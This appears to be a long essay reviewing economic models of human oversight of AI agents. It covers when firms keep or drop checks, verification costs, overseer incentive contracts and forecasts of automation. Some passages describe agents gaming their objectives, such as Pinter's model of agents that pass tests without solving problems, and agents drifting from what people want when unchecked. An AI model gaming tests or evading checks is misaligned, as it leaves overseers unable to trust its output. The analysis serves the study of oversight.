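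The assumption that nothing else changes matters a lot here, because people with unlimited free software would use it to automate some of the other 98% of the economy and to do research. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

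### If some tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti simulate that exception too, by assuming that 3% of tasks can never be automated. Baumol's slow sector then comes to dominate the economy. Labor's share of income rises toward 100%, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do everything, labor's share falls to zero.

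In the version based on private business, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of steady wages and growth would not show whether all of the income will go to human work or none of it.

A labor share near 100% also doesn't mean that everyone does well. In the model, any worker can move to the tasks that machines can't do, so everyone earns the same wage. If only a few people could do those tasks, they would earn a scarcity premium and the rest would compete with machines. The model has only one kind of worker, so it can't show whether this would happen.

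### When no step needs a person

Restrepo works out the opposite limit. In his model, AI can do every kind of work at a finite cost in computing power, and computing power grows without limit. People and computers add to the same total:

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

X is the amount of some kind of work done, L is human labor, Q is the computing power used for it, and α is how much computing power replaces one unit of labor.

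Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Other work, which he calls supplementary, can stay at the same level without limiting growth. He proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. If people alone did some of it, the amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and at some point it would be worth using computing power to do it. He lists decision-making among the possible bottlenecks and judicial work among the examples of supplementary work.

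This is why wages in his model end up equal to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Suppose $30 of computing can match an hour of the billing engineer's judgment. Setting the refund policy is still essential, but the company no longer needs a person to do it, so it will pay at most $30 for that hour, whether the policy affects a thousand customers or a billion.

The fall from a scarcity premium to this level can be abrupt. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is what limits automation. But if the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate the work, pay for a skill drops as soon as someone works out how to automate the last task that uses it. Until then, people with that skill could earn a great deal.

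Restrepo's limit may be a long way off for some work. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, all the world's computers amount to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But matching one skill may take less computing than a whole brain does, so these figures are weak evidence that the engineer's pay is safe.

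He also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before any automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that this is reassuring, because the comparison starts from a world without automation and workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that scarce materials could limit growth even if labor doesn't, and that AI may stay too expensive for some tasks long after it becomes able to do them. A study they cite estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks computer vision could already perform, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

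*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that a single exception is enough to overturn the result. If machines can never do one essential physical task, human labor can persist even with unlimited computing power. The title refers to the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. A physical exception would protect electricians but would not directly help people who set refund policy. It might even make overseers more expensive without making them more useful, since companies would have to outbid the electrical trade for anyone who could do either job.

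Catalini and colleagues, who expect verification to be the lasting shortage, object to a different part of Restrepo's model, the assumption that AI systems need no human guidance. They argue that without enough human oversight, more agent labor produces "counterfeit utility", or output that appears valuable but isn't. Restrepo's result applies to the engineer only if the company can tell, without asking a person, that the $30 judgment is as good as the engineer's.

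### The dispute over weak links

Many people who build AI expect far faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), which responds to an earlier version of their paper, argues that the model has little that is specific to AI. In the model, for example, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. If human review limits what thousands of agents can do, automating review becomes one of the most profitable things an AI company could work on.

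The essay also objects that decades of past data can't reflect what AI researchers have learned in the last few years, and that AI may behave more like a growing population of digital workers than like better machinery. The faster of the two simulations partly accounts for this by assuming that every machine improves like a computer. But it still starts from a historical trend, and its weak links don't disappear until about 2060.

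AI can also help people with tasks that machines can't do alone, but the model rules this out by assigning each task to either a person or a machine. This objection matters most for oversight. In the table for σ = 1/2, a company with a hundred units of machine input gains almost nothing by doubling that input. A tool that let the engineer judge twice as many changes, equally well, would nearly double output, from 1.98 to 3.92, even though the engineer would remain the weak link.

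A more basic difficulty is that a low σ doesn't determine which input is the weak link. If general-purpose AI and robots could soon do nearly all essential work, a shortage of electricity might limit growth instead, and that shortage wouldn't make human attention more valuable.

Economists reply that weak links have persisted through enormous improvements in technology before. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to choose which ones are worth doing. Jones accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to come late because they require automating the vast majority of weak links.

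I find this convincing about computers but less so about AI. Spreadsheets were never likely to take over the choice of what to calculate. But choosing which hypothesis to test, another of Jones's examples, is part of the job that AI companies are trying to automate.

### Agents that work well together

The models so far treat machine input as a quantity, as if a hundred agents always did a hundred times the work of one. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) separate an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. Competence raises output per worker in a company of any size. Coordination determines how large a company can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing the work. They set σ at 1/2, so a company is held back by whichever skill it has less of.

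The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both coding and writing and would earn 0.70 on their own, but they earn 2.41 in a company because they make everyone else more productive. The model then adds AI that any company can copy at a computing cost of 1 per copy, measured in the same units as pay.

| | Coordinator's pay | Coder's or writer's pay |
|---|---|---|
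| No AI | 2.41 | 4.15 |
| AI that matches the average person at tasks and coordination | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| AI that beats everyone at tasks but coordinates no better | 0.48 | 0.39 |

As AI gets better at tasks, coordinators go from earning 58% as much as specialists to earning 23% more, but their own pay falls by 80%. An overseer could likewise become the most valuable person in the company while becoming much cheaper to hire. Competition from AI also lowers the price of what the companies sell, so the lower pay doesn't necessarily buy less.

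If AI also becomes better than people at coordination, the coordinators lose their jobs, but the coders and writers keep theirs. Imas and colleagues think current agents are still poor at coordination. They quote Noam Brown of OpenAI, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together and most of the rest to single agents that can work for longer. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

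The numbers come from an invented economy of 14 people, so their size means little, but the example shows that a weak link with σ = 1/2 need not raise the pay of the people who supply it. In the earlier table, the number of machines per unit of attention rose while the price of output stayed the same. In this example, the price falls, and AI can supply some of the coordination itself.

### How long will the human step stay essential?

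The models differ mainly on whether an essential step will keep needing a person, and for how long. Economic history can't settle that, so forecasts of AI capabilities matter a great deal. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

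These dates are compatible with slow growth for a while, because AI could replace top researchers in 2027 while nursing homes and building sites still needed people. But deciding what to investigate is a large part of a top researcher's job. AI that could do this would remove the human step Jones describes from at least one field, decades earlier than the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti suggests.

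The billing company might still need its engineer. An agent that designs excellent experiments may not know what the company promised its customers, and the company has to find out whether the agent's judgment is good before relying on it. The engineer could stay essential for several years just because nobody has established that the agent is ready.

The expected length of that period affects what companies do now. Suppose it takes two years and $150,000 to train someone to judge refund policy, and the person's judgment is then worth $100,000 a year more than it costs. The company recovers the money three and a half years after training begins. If people will be needed for decades, the training is a good investment. If AI can do the same job by the end of 2028, a company that starts training someone now will lose all the money, however valuable human judgment becomes in the meantime.

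Software that takes two months to set up and helps the current engineer review more changes could be worth buying under either forecast. A company that believes the short forecasts will therefore buy tools and train nobody. If those forecasts are wrong, it will have many more agents by 2029 but no additional people who can judge the agents' work.

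## Theory: models of when a firm keeps, drops or improves the human check

A company that expects AI to match its engineer's judgment by 2028 has little reason to train a second engineer, but it still has to decide what to do about the checks it runs today. When human attention becomes more valuable, the company has more reason to drop a check, but also more reason to make it faster. The choice depends on a few quantities the company can try to estimate.

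### A rule for a single check

A firm should check an item if the losses the check prevents exceed the cost of the person's time:

$$\text{error rate} \times \text{share caught} \times \text{loss per error} \;>\; \text{price of attention} \times \text{hours per check}$$

Suppose the billing company's agents get 2% of changes wrong, the engineer catches 60% of those errors, and each error that gets through costs the company $5,000. Checking a change then prevents an average loss of $60. If the check takes half an hour and the engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, it costs $50 and the company should keep it. At $200 an hour, it costs $100 and the company should drop it. But if a new tool shows the engineer which customers a change affects and cuts the check to 12 minutes, it costs $40 even at $200 an hour, and the company should keep it.

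*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar rule but includes the cost of fixing the errors a check finds. In its model, a person who catches an AI error has to redo the task, which takes effort and sometimes fails. If redoing a change costs $400 and works 90% of the time, catching an error saves $4,100 instead of $5,000, and the check prevents about $49 in losses. The 12-minute check still saves more than it costs, but an error that loses only $400 isn't worth looking for.

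By making the check faster, the tool might also help the engineer catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reviewing the work of a computer-using agent missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps at length. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Greater accuracy alone would not give the firm a reason to keep the check here, because at $200 an hour a half-hour check that caught every error would only break even.

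### When a better tool pays for itself

Tools have fixed costs, so their value depends on how many items they are used on. Suppose this tool rents for $10,000 a month and the engineer's time is worth $200 an hour.

| Loss per error | Losses a check prevents | Net value of a half-hour check | Net value of a 12-minute check | Changes a month needed to pay for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $36 | −$64 | −$4 | It never pays |
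| $5,000 | $60 | −$40 | $20 | 500 |
| $10,000 | $120 | $20 | $80 | 167 |

If the loss is $10,000, the company would check changes even without the tool, so the tool is worth the $60 of time it saves on each change.

A tool that saves time becomes more valuable as time gets more expensive only while the company would otherwise do the check the slow way. With a loss of $5,000, the tool is worth $30 a change when attention costs $100 an hour and $36 when it costs $120. At $120, the half-hour check stops being worthwhile, so the alternative to the tool is no check at all. Any further rise only adds to the cost of the 12 minutes the check takes with the tool, and at $300 an hour the tool is worth nothing.

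A company with 300 changes a month would therefore keep the half-hour check if attention costs $100 an hour, buy the tool at $120 an hour and stop checking at $200. With 1,000 changes a month, it would buy the tool at all three prices. Cheap agents raise both the number of changes and the price of attention, so they can lead a company either to buy the tool or to stop checking. More reliable agents make a company more likely to drop the check, because there are fewer errors to find.

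The company could also look for a cheaper reviewer. Demirer and colleagues point out that an employer pays for all the skills a job requires, even during the minutes that use few of them. A university, for example, pays a professor's rate for wiping the board. Suppose a junior reviewer earns $60 an hour, takes half an hour and catches 40% of errors. The check costs $30 and prevents $40 in losses. But if the engineer has to spend ten minutes explaining each change, that adds $33, and the company is better off with no check.

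### Checking only some of the changes

The rule looks at each change separately, so it recommends checking either every change of a given kind or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to do something in between. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews. The average cost of an action is then

$$T(a) = c(1-a) + h\,a\,(1+\beta a)$$

where c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread when unreviewed actions build on one another. If β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If errors do spread and h is below c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), as long as that is less than 1.

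Without the tool, a check at $200 an hour costs $100 and prevents $60 of harm. The company should review nothing if errors don't spread, but it should review 78% of changes if β is 1.5. Errors in refund code can spread because agents build later changes on earlier ones. The formula is a conceptual model and nobody has estimated β for this kind of work, but any value above one third would justify some reviews.

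Spot checks also let the company test whether its estimate of the error rate is still right. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes a month and checks 50 at random, losing $40 on each check, or $2,000 a month. It should find an error about every other month if the rate is 2%, but about three a month if the rate has risen to 10%. At 10%, checking every change would be worth $200,000 a month more than it costs, which is far more than the $2,000 a month lost on spot checks.

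### One check for several steps

Most agent work takes several steps, and a firm can save attention by checking only the last one. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a person can do a step by hand or check the AI's attempt at it. The firm can also join neighboring steps into a chain, in which the AI does all of them and a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. When a check takes time t and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

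$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

Their example has three steps. The times could be minutes:

| | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two by hand and check the AI's work on the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt takes 4 minutes to check, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. A person is quicker than the AI at step 2, but the firm still gives that step to the AI because a human step in the middle would break the chain.

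Human checkpoints can therefore disappear suddenly as AI improves. In a version with only the last two steps, the firm doesn't use AI until the AI can get the easy step right half the time. At that point, the AI does the easy step, and a person checks it and does the hard one. When the AI's success rate on the easy step reaches about 92%, the firm chains the two steps, although the AI still gets the hard one right only about 42% of the time.

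This works because the final check in the model catches every failure, so a failed attempt only means trying again. If the check in the three-step example misses 5% of failures, about 13% of the results the person accepts are wrong, compared with 0.6% when a person does the first two steps perfectly. The chain still saves about 22 minutes, but it isn't worthwhile if each wrong result loses the firm more than about three hours of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, which makes missed failures a serious problem for long chains.

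The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a person can do a step in 8 minutes or spend 6 minutes checking each attempt by an AI that gets it right 70% of the time. The AI needs 1.43 attempts on average, so checking takes 8.6 minutes and it is faster for the person to do the step. But if two such steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the expected time falls from 16 minutes to 12.2. A firm that can group its human steps together will need fewer checks.

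Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in American occupations, using a language model's estimate of the order of tasks in each job and data on what people do with Claude. Runs of consecutive tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. In business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, the average was 1.16, again longer than chance would produce. These associations are weak evidence about oversight because the data don't show whether a person checked the work between tasks. The usage data also date from 2025 or earlier, and agents now work through much longer tasks.

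### Adding overseers or bypassing them

The gains from removing human steps look much larger across a whole firm. In the economy with σ = 1/2 from the previous section, one unit of human attention and 100 units of machine input produce 1.98 units of output. Doubling the human attention raises this to 3.92. If machines also supplied 100 units of judgment as good as a person's, output would be 100. Even if the firm had to divide its existing 100 units of machine input between doing the work and judging it, output would be about 50.

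| Machine input | Output with one unit of attention | Gain from a second unit of attention | Gain from machine judgment that matches the machine input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 998 |

Once there is far more work waiting than people can judge, adding agents no longer makes an overseer's hour more productive. Machine judgment removes this limit, so its value grows with the amount of work waiting to be judged. A firm with 1,000 units of machine input gains 500 times as much from bypassing its overseer as from hiring another.

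These figures assume that the firm can sell up to 500 times as much at the same price and that machine judgment is perfect. Machines may instead approve some bad output. If each bad unit destroys as much value as ten good ones create, a firm with 100 units of machine input still does better by bypassing people than by hiring a second overseer, as long as less than about 9% of the output is bad. If each bad unit destroys as much value as 100 good ones create, the limit is just under 1%.

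Better tools for overseers can produce the same gains. If a tool let one person judge 100 times as much work just as well, output would also be 100. But the tool would have to improve each time the firm added agents, while a firm that trusts machine judgment can buy more of it along with the agents. This is a reason to expect growing pressure to bypass people, even if a second overseer would be a good investment.

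### Which work goes unchecked

Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is

$$c_H = \frac{w \, t}{S}$$

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some coding errors in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. The model counts the whole wait as a cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome during that time. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting.

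A firm gives a task to agents if automating it costs less than the wage. It verifies the result if verification costs less than a budget B, the most that safety is worth to the firm. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "safe industrial zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up the "runaway risk zone", where firms may use agents anyway.

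Suppose tasks that are harder to automate take proportionally longer to verify. If firms can afford to automate the easiest 50% of tasks and verify the easiest 60%, they can check everything their agents do. If computing power doubles, agents can do all the tasks, but 40% go unchecked.

The same thing can happen without any improvement in AI. In the simplest version of the model, a higher wage makes more tasks worth automating and fewer worth verifying. Suppose again that 50% of tasks are worth automating and 60% are worth verifying. If the wage rises by 20%, agents do 60% of tasks but only 50% are worth verifying, so a tenth of all tasks go unchecked.

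The harm from unchecked work can grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose agents do 100 units of work and people can verify 60. If a tenth of the 40 unchecked units are bad, there are 4 bad units. If the agents' work doubles and people can still verify only 60 units, 140 go unchecked and 14 of those are bad.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that agents drift further from what people want as the gap between automation and verification widens. They assume the rate of drift rather than estimating it. Such drift is plausible if companies keep retraining agents to score well on things they can measure, but less plausible for an agent that nobody retrains.

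Firms can use AI to check AI, which may cost almost nothing, but a checker built from a similar model may miss the same errors as the agent. Suppose the billing company supplements its 12-minute human check with an automated one that it believes catches 40% of errors. It expects the error rate to fall from 2% to 1.2%. At that rate, the human check would prevent only $36 in losses at a cost of $40, so the company drops it. If the automated check really catches only 5% of errors, the human check would have prevented $57 in losses and was worth keeping. Without it, the company has no independent way to notice that the automated check misses most errors.

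### Where experienced checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues describe a possible "verification cost disease", in which experts' pay rises faster with experience than their checking speed does. Suppose an expert with twice the experience checks in half the time but earns 2.8 times as much. Each check then costs 40% more because of a scarcity premium rather than a Baumol effect.

If a less experienced person can do the check at all, the firm should hire that person rather than a more experienced one. Baumol's cost disease therefore matters only where novices can't do the check.

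Automating routine work can make experts scarcer still. In the model, people gain experience from doing measurable work or from simulated practice, and they lose some of it every year. In the long run,

$$S = \frac{\text{routine work} + \text{simulated practice}}{\text{yearly rate of loss}}$$

If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and at the same wage a check costs twice as much. With a loss rate of 10% a year, experience has fallen by only a quarter after seven years, and a check costs a third more. A firm that automates its junior work therefore gets the savings at once but most of the cost years later. Catalini and colleagues cite falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that this has begun.

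The formula doesn't count checking as a source of experience, so someone who spends every day reviewing agents' changes gains none. That seems too pessimistic. If reviewing teaches people even half as much as doing the work, the loss of experience would be much smaller. Reviewing also teaches the agents, because each correction can become training data. Experts who check an agent's work therefore help to automate their own, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse".

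Their case for training also depends on what happens to pay. They show that more practice makes more work verifiable, but they hold the wage fixed. Under the cost disease, more experience makes verification more expensive. Both can be true, because one person who becomes exceptionally experienced can charge a premium, but if a thousand people gain the same experience, competition among them removes the premium. The model uses a single number for experience, so it can't represent the difference between these cases.

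### What depends on the assumption that σ = 1

Catalini and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between measurable work and the human work of steering and verification. They treat people and verified agents as perfect substitutes within measurable work. They chose this form because it is simple to work with, and they give no estimate of σ.

The choice of σ matters for their claim that verification strictly caps the value of what agents produce. With equal weights, more verified work can raise output without limit if σ = 1, but can't double it if σ = 1/2. In their core model, whether people can verify a task depends on the cost per task, not on the number of tasks, so verified work can keep growing without more human hours. Verified work is capped only if people can check no more than a fixed number of items. They argue that such a limit exists, but it doesn't follow from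 their choice of σ.

The assumption also keeps human steering and verification at a constant share of labor income, but with σ = 1/2 that share would approach 100%.

The price of attention also depends on σ. In the previous section's examples, a hundredfold increase in machine input made an hour of attention ten times as valuable with σ = 1 but only about four times as valuable with σ = 1/2. Suppose a check costs $10 before the increase and prevents $60 in losses. Afterward it costs $100 with σ = 1, so the firm drops it, but only about $40 with σ = 1/2, so the firm keeps it. Catalini and colleagues set σ = 1, which gives firms a stronger reason to drop checks than they would have if people and agents were harder to substitute for each other.

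Demirer and colleagues derive a formula for the whole economy in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people who manage AI, people who work by hand, and capital is below 1. They too assume the value of σ.

The rest of the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* holds even if σ is different. Firms will still leave work unchecked if verification costs more than it is worth to them, people will lose experience if they stop practicing, and a firm will check too little if others bear the losses from its mistakes.

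### When someone else pays for the error

Suppose the billing company bears only $2,000 of each $5,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. A check then prevents $24 of the company's own losses. At $200 an hour, even the 12-minute check costs $40, so the company drops it, although it would have prevented $60 of losses in total. The company also has no reason to rent the tool, however many changes it makes.

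The gap can be much larger when agents replace human judgment entirely. In the example with 100 units of machine input, suppose 5% of the output is bad and each bad unit destroys as much value as 100 good ones create. If the firm pays for a tenth of that harm, it gains 45 units, while society as a whole loses 405. Catalini and colleagues warn about this outcome. They also note that one firm's checking can produce tools and knowledge that help others, and the firm has little reason to pay for that benefit.

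Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert some computing power from the owner's work to tasks that only look like success, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more they divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every firm. More verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, even though each firm ignores its effect on that shared risk when deciding how much to verify. When verification leads agents to do more useful work, firms want more workers to go with it, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, and because the agents' objective includes profit, they again divert more computing power.

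That offsetting effect requires agents that respond to market wages, which an agent fixing refund code probably doesn't do. Pinter also finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, because it reduces the shared risk without reducing useful production.

A similar gap exists between a firm and its employees. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a person gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time. Succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 units to the person and 26 to the firm. Suppose the task takes 2 units of effort and the person is too poor at spotting AI errors to bother checking. By handing the task to the AI, the person saves 2 units and loses 1.4 from lower accuracy. The firm loses 2.6 from the lower accuracy and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort.

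A better AI can make this worse. If the task takes only 1 unit of effort, the person does it by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time, but hands it to the AI once that reaches 70%. The person then gains 0.3 units and the firm loses 1. Huang and colleagues find that such losses are less common when the firm can observe checking and rewards people for it.

The paper illustrates the model with a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients. The clinician was fully correct on 17 cases alone and on 15 with AI help, but took a third less time with the AI. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI did any harm, but the time saved explains why someone might accept a small loss of accuracy.

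Catalini and colleagues propose making firms pay for more of the harm through liability law and compulsory insurance. If the billing company had to pay the full $5,000, the 12-minute check would be worth doing again. Renting the tool would also be worthwhile at more than 500 changes a month. This approach works less well when harm appears years later, when nobody can trace it to one firm, or when the firm can't pay. It may also concentrate the market, because the best verifiers would gather at the few firms rich enough to insure what their agents do.

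Their other remedies would make checking easier or less necessary. Records that AI agents can't alter and tools that make the agents' behavior easier to inspect would help people find errors sooner. Simulated practice could replace some of the routine work that used to train experts, although Catalini and colleagues concede that AI can learn any task people can simulate perfectly. Developers could also design agents that switch to cautious behavior when nobody can check them.

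Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent errors, but not necessarily to employ people to check for them. If the billing company pays for every error, halving the agents' error rate from 2% to 1% saves $50 on each unchecked change. The 12-minute check, at $200 an hour, costs $40 but would then prevent only $30 in losses, so the company would be right to drop it.

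## Contract models and experiments: do overseers stay attentive and skilled?

The rule for keeping a check assumes that the billing engineer catches 60% of errors whenever the company asks for a review. But the company can't see how carefully the engineer reads. An engineer who glances at a change files the same approval as one who studies it for 12 minutes, and if the agents are nearly always right, the results will look the same for months. Economists have worked out what it would cost to keep overseers careful under these conditions, and researchers have tested parts of the answer on recruiters, radiologists and programmers.

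### The human-AI contracting paradox

Suppose a careful check costs an overseer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of the agent's errors, while a glance costs nothing and catches none. The company can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. A careful check makes the bonus more likely only when the agent has made an error, so the overseer will bother only if

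$$\text{error rate} \times 80\% \times \text{bonus} \;\geq\; \$2$$

| Agent's error rate | Bonus needed per correct item | Average pay per item | Losses a careful check prevents, at $5,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $24.50 | $400 |
| 1% | $250 | $249.50 | $40 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $2,499.50 | $4 |

The check takes the same $2 of effort in every row, but the pay rises because the overseer also collects the bonus on every item the agent got right without help. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

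If the company could see the checker's effort and pay $2 for it, the check would be worth buying even at an error rate of 0.1%. If the company instead has to pay a bonus for correct results, the check stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 2.5%. The company then gives up checks that would save it far more than $2 each.

The paradox depends on pay that can't fall below zero, so the company could avoid it by fining overseers instead. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of $2,500 for each error that gets through would motivate a careful check just as well. A careful overseer would pay the fine on only one item in 5,000, an average of 50 cents an item. But few people would sign that contract, and many couldn't pay the fine.

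Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more complicated bonuses don't solve the problem if they depend only on whether results are correct. With a fixed bonus per correct item, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes might slow the growth to the logarithm of 1/p, but pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks of ordinary items have the same weakness, because the AI got most of those items right.

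### Paying people to find errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. Suppose the company secretly makes the agent's output wrong on 5% of items and pays $50 for each planted error the overseer corrects. A careful check then earns the overseer 5% × 80% × $50 = $2 on average, however reliable the agent is.

The company could also pay for the real errors that overseers catch, as software companies do when they reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward would have to be $2,500 per error, but the average cost would still be $2 an item, because the company pays nothing for the items the agent got right. But a careful overseer would wait an average of 1,250 items between rewards, compared with 25 when the company plants errors. Planting errors also lets the company count how many of them the overseer missed.

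Planted errors have to look like real mistakes, though. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected. Old mistakes look more natural, but a company with a reliable agent may have few. The company also needs a way to ensure that a planted error in refund code never reaches a customer.

In tests by Yin and colleagues, their method reached a given statistical precision with about 80% less money on survey data and about 70% less on protein data. But the researchers simulated the labelers and assumed they would respond to bonuses as the model predicts, so the tests don't show whether real overseers would.

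### Why a company might choose worse AI

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the paradox can lead companies to delay adopting advanced AI, to rely on it completely and accept occasional failures, or to prefer less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Choosing a less accurate agent can be rational. Suppose each error costs $40,000. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time costs the company $400 an item without checks. With careful checks it costs $329.50, including $80 for the errors that get through and $249.50 for the overseer. With an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, the overseer needs a bonus of only $125 and the total cost is $284.50, so the company would choose the worse agent. If the company used planted errors, the better agent would cost about $82 plus the cost of planting them, and the company would have no reason to choose the worse one.

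An agent that fails in predictable places also makes overseers cheaper to motivate. Suppose a tenth of refund changes involve foreign currencies and the agent makes all its errors there. Its error rate is then 1% overall but 10% on those changes. The company can skip reviewing the rest and pay the $25 bonus only on the foreign-currency changes, for an average of $2.45 across all changes instead of $249.50. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to rely on AI a "third skill", alongside reviewing its work and fixing it.

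### Who should have the final say?

A person may also try harder if the decision is theirs. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI sometimes finds the best option for the firm, at no extra cost. The person has to work to learn which options are good, and may prefer one that isn't best for the firm. The billing engineer, for example, might favor generous refunds because they lead to fewer angry emails.

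Suppose the person's favorite option is worth 80 to the firm, compared with 100 for the best one, and the person gets half as much satisfaction from the AI's choice as from their own. With a simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues also use, the model gives:

| AI's chance of finding the best option | Person's effort if the person decides | Value to the firm | Person's effort if the AI decides | Value to the firm |
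|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 50% | 75% | 72.5 | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 63% | 78 | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 55% | 84.5 | 10% | 91 |

Effort here is the chance that the person learns which options are good. It falls in both cases as the AI improves, but it falls faster when the AI decides, because the person's work then matters only if the AI has found nothing. An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) shows a similar loss in a different model, where the effort people stop making can be worth more than the help they get when AI is unreliable.

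In this example, the firm should leave the decision with the person when the AI succeeds half the time and give it to the AI when it succeeds three-quarters of the time. Once the AI has the decision, the person has little reason to stay involved. If the firm wants a careful human opinion in the 10% of cases where the best AI in the table finds nothing, it will rarely get one.

Athey and colleagues also find that a firm might use an AI whose choices the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid them. If a billing company did this, its engineer would probably leave.

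### When AI makes carelessness easier

Overseers can use AI too, and it may help them do a passable review more than it helps them do a careful one. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) shows how this could leave both the company and the worker worse off.

Suppose a successful review is worth $240. A careful review always succeeds and costs the worker $20 of effort, while a quick one succeeds 80% of the time and costs $10. The company has to pay $50 per success to make care worthwhile, which leaves it $190. Now AI cuts the effort to $18 for a careful review and $4 for a quick one. Because a quick review now saves the worker $14 of effort instead of $10, the company would have to pay $70 per success to get careful reviews, which would leave it $170. It settles for quick reviews at $4 each and keeps $188 on average. The company is $2 worse off than before, and the worker, who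 used to come out $30 ahead, only breaks even.

The company may not avoid this by refusing to buy AI, because workers may use it on their own. The example also assumes the worker has no better offer elsewhere. In the model, good outside offers make companies more likely to keep paying for careful work, since they have to pay well anyway.

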